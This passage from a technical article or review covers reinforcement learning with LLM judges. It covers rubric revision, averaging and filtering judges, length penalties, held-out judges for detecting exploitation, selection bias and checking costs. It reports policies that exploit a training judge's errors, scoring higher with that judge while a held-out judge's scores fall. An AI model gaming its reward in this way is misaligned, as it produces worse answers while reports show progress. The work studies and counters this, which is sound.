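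*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the distance the policy moves depends only on the penalty weight β, not on whether the scores are right. The penalty can therefore limit the damage from a bad reward but can't detect that the reward is bad. Calculations in the paper also show that a reward ranking only the best 10% of answers correctly can still train a policy well. If the reward ranks the best answers in reverse, performance collapses as the policy drifts.

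Ordinary rubrics are least reliable when comparing strong answers. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the request alone picked the better answer in 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model and 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, counting ties as errors.

To improve the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and add criteria that separate them. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required them to mention urgent imaging. The longer version of the method repeats this with the two answers that score highest under the revised rubric. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B.

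| Rubric | General requests | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the request alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers from various models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. But the HealthBench score, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, the revised rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. They still picked the better of two strong answers less than half the time.

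### Several judges and shorter answers

Averaging two judges' ratings may not correct the mistakes of either. In *Judging the Judges*, a policy trained on the average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by policies trained with each judge alone.

Ignoring attempts on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. The program ignores an attempt by giving it the average score of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero. The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to the judge with higher confidence in its rating. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

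The method's score depends heavily on how much disagreement between the two judges it tolerates. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the score was 0.330 with the chosen threshold, 0.301 with a slightly stricter one, 0.273 with a slightly looser one and 0.314 with no filter. The filter also can't remove mistakes that both judges make, and it discards attempts in which only one judge noticed a dangerous error.

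The same experiments tested a penalty for long answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the penalty shortened the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that gain may come from avoiding a cutoff, because the test truncated answers at about 4,000 characters, and 43% of answers from the policy trained without the penalty were affected. A length penalty stops the policy from collecting points by adding more material, but it doesn't prevent false answers.

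### A judge kept out of training

The dropout experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to detect exploitation of the training judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues used their three-model panel. A held-out score that falls while the training score rises suggests exploitation. In the ordinary medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. If Claude had scored every answer ten points too low, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't turn downward. A bias against a style that the policy gradually adopts could still cause a false alarm, so someone should read the answers before stopping a run.

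One alternative to a held-out judge is the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. Another is an automated detector that Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, developed to look for exploitation in the training attempts.

A held-out judge is informative only as long as nothing selects for its mistakes. If a developer trains 20 equally good models and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Consistent biases are worse because they add up over rounds of selection. If the judge overrates closing summaries, choosing the top model in every round favors models that write more of them, even though the judge never supplied a training reward.

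This kind of selection is common in research. Yu and colleagues compared methods on 15 benchmarks and, for each method, reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks. *Judging the Judges* chose its disagreement threshold for medicine using questions from its final test. The effect may be small in both cases because there were few options to choose from. A developer can use one judge to select models and save another, with unseen tasks, for a final check. If the developer adjusts the model after a bad result on that check, the second judge has become part of the selection too.

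### What stronger checking costs

Yang, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. The estimates below assume 600 training steps of 1,024 attempts each, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per judgment. They also assume that a human review takes five minutes at $25 an hour.

| Checking | Total cost |
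|---|---|
| Cheap judge on every attempt | $1,100 |
| The same, plus the strong judge on 1,000 answers every 20 steps | $2,300 |
| The same, plus 20 human reviews every 20 steps | $3,500 |
| Strong judge on every attempt | $24,000 |

Audits are much cheaper, but they only help the developer decide when to stop training. The policy still learns from the cheap judge's mistakes. A strong training judge prevents many of them, so useful training can continue for longer. If every judge uses the same rubric, neither option reveals what the rubric leaves out, so auditors should grade some answers without it.

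The choice also depends on how much each attempt costs. For short written answers, judging can be a large part of the budget, which favors audits. StateAct's attempts at OSWorld 2.0 cost about $7.80 each, while a strong judgment in this estimate costs about four cents. Even if a long trajectory made the judgment 20 times as expensive, it would add only about 10% to the cost of the attempt.
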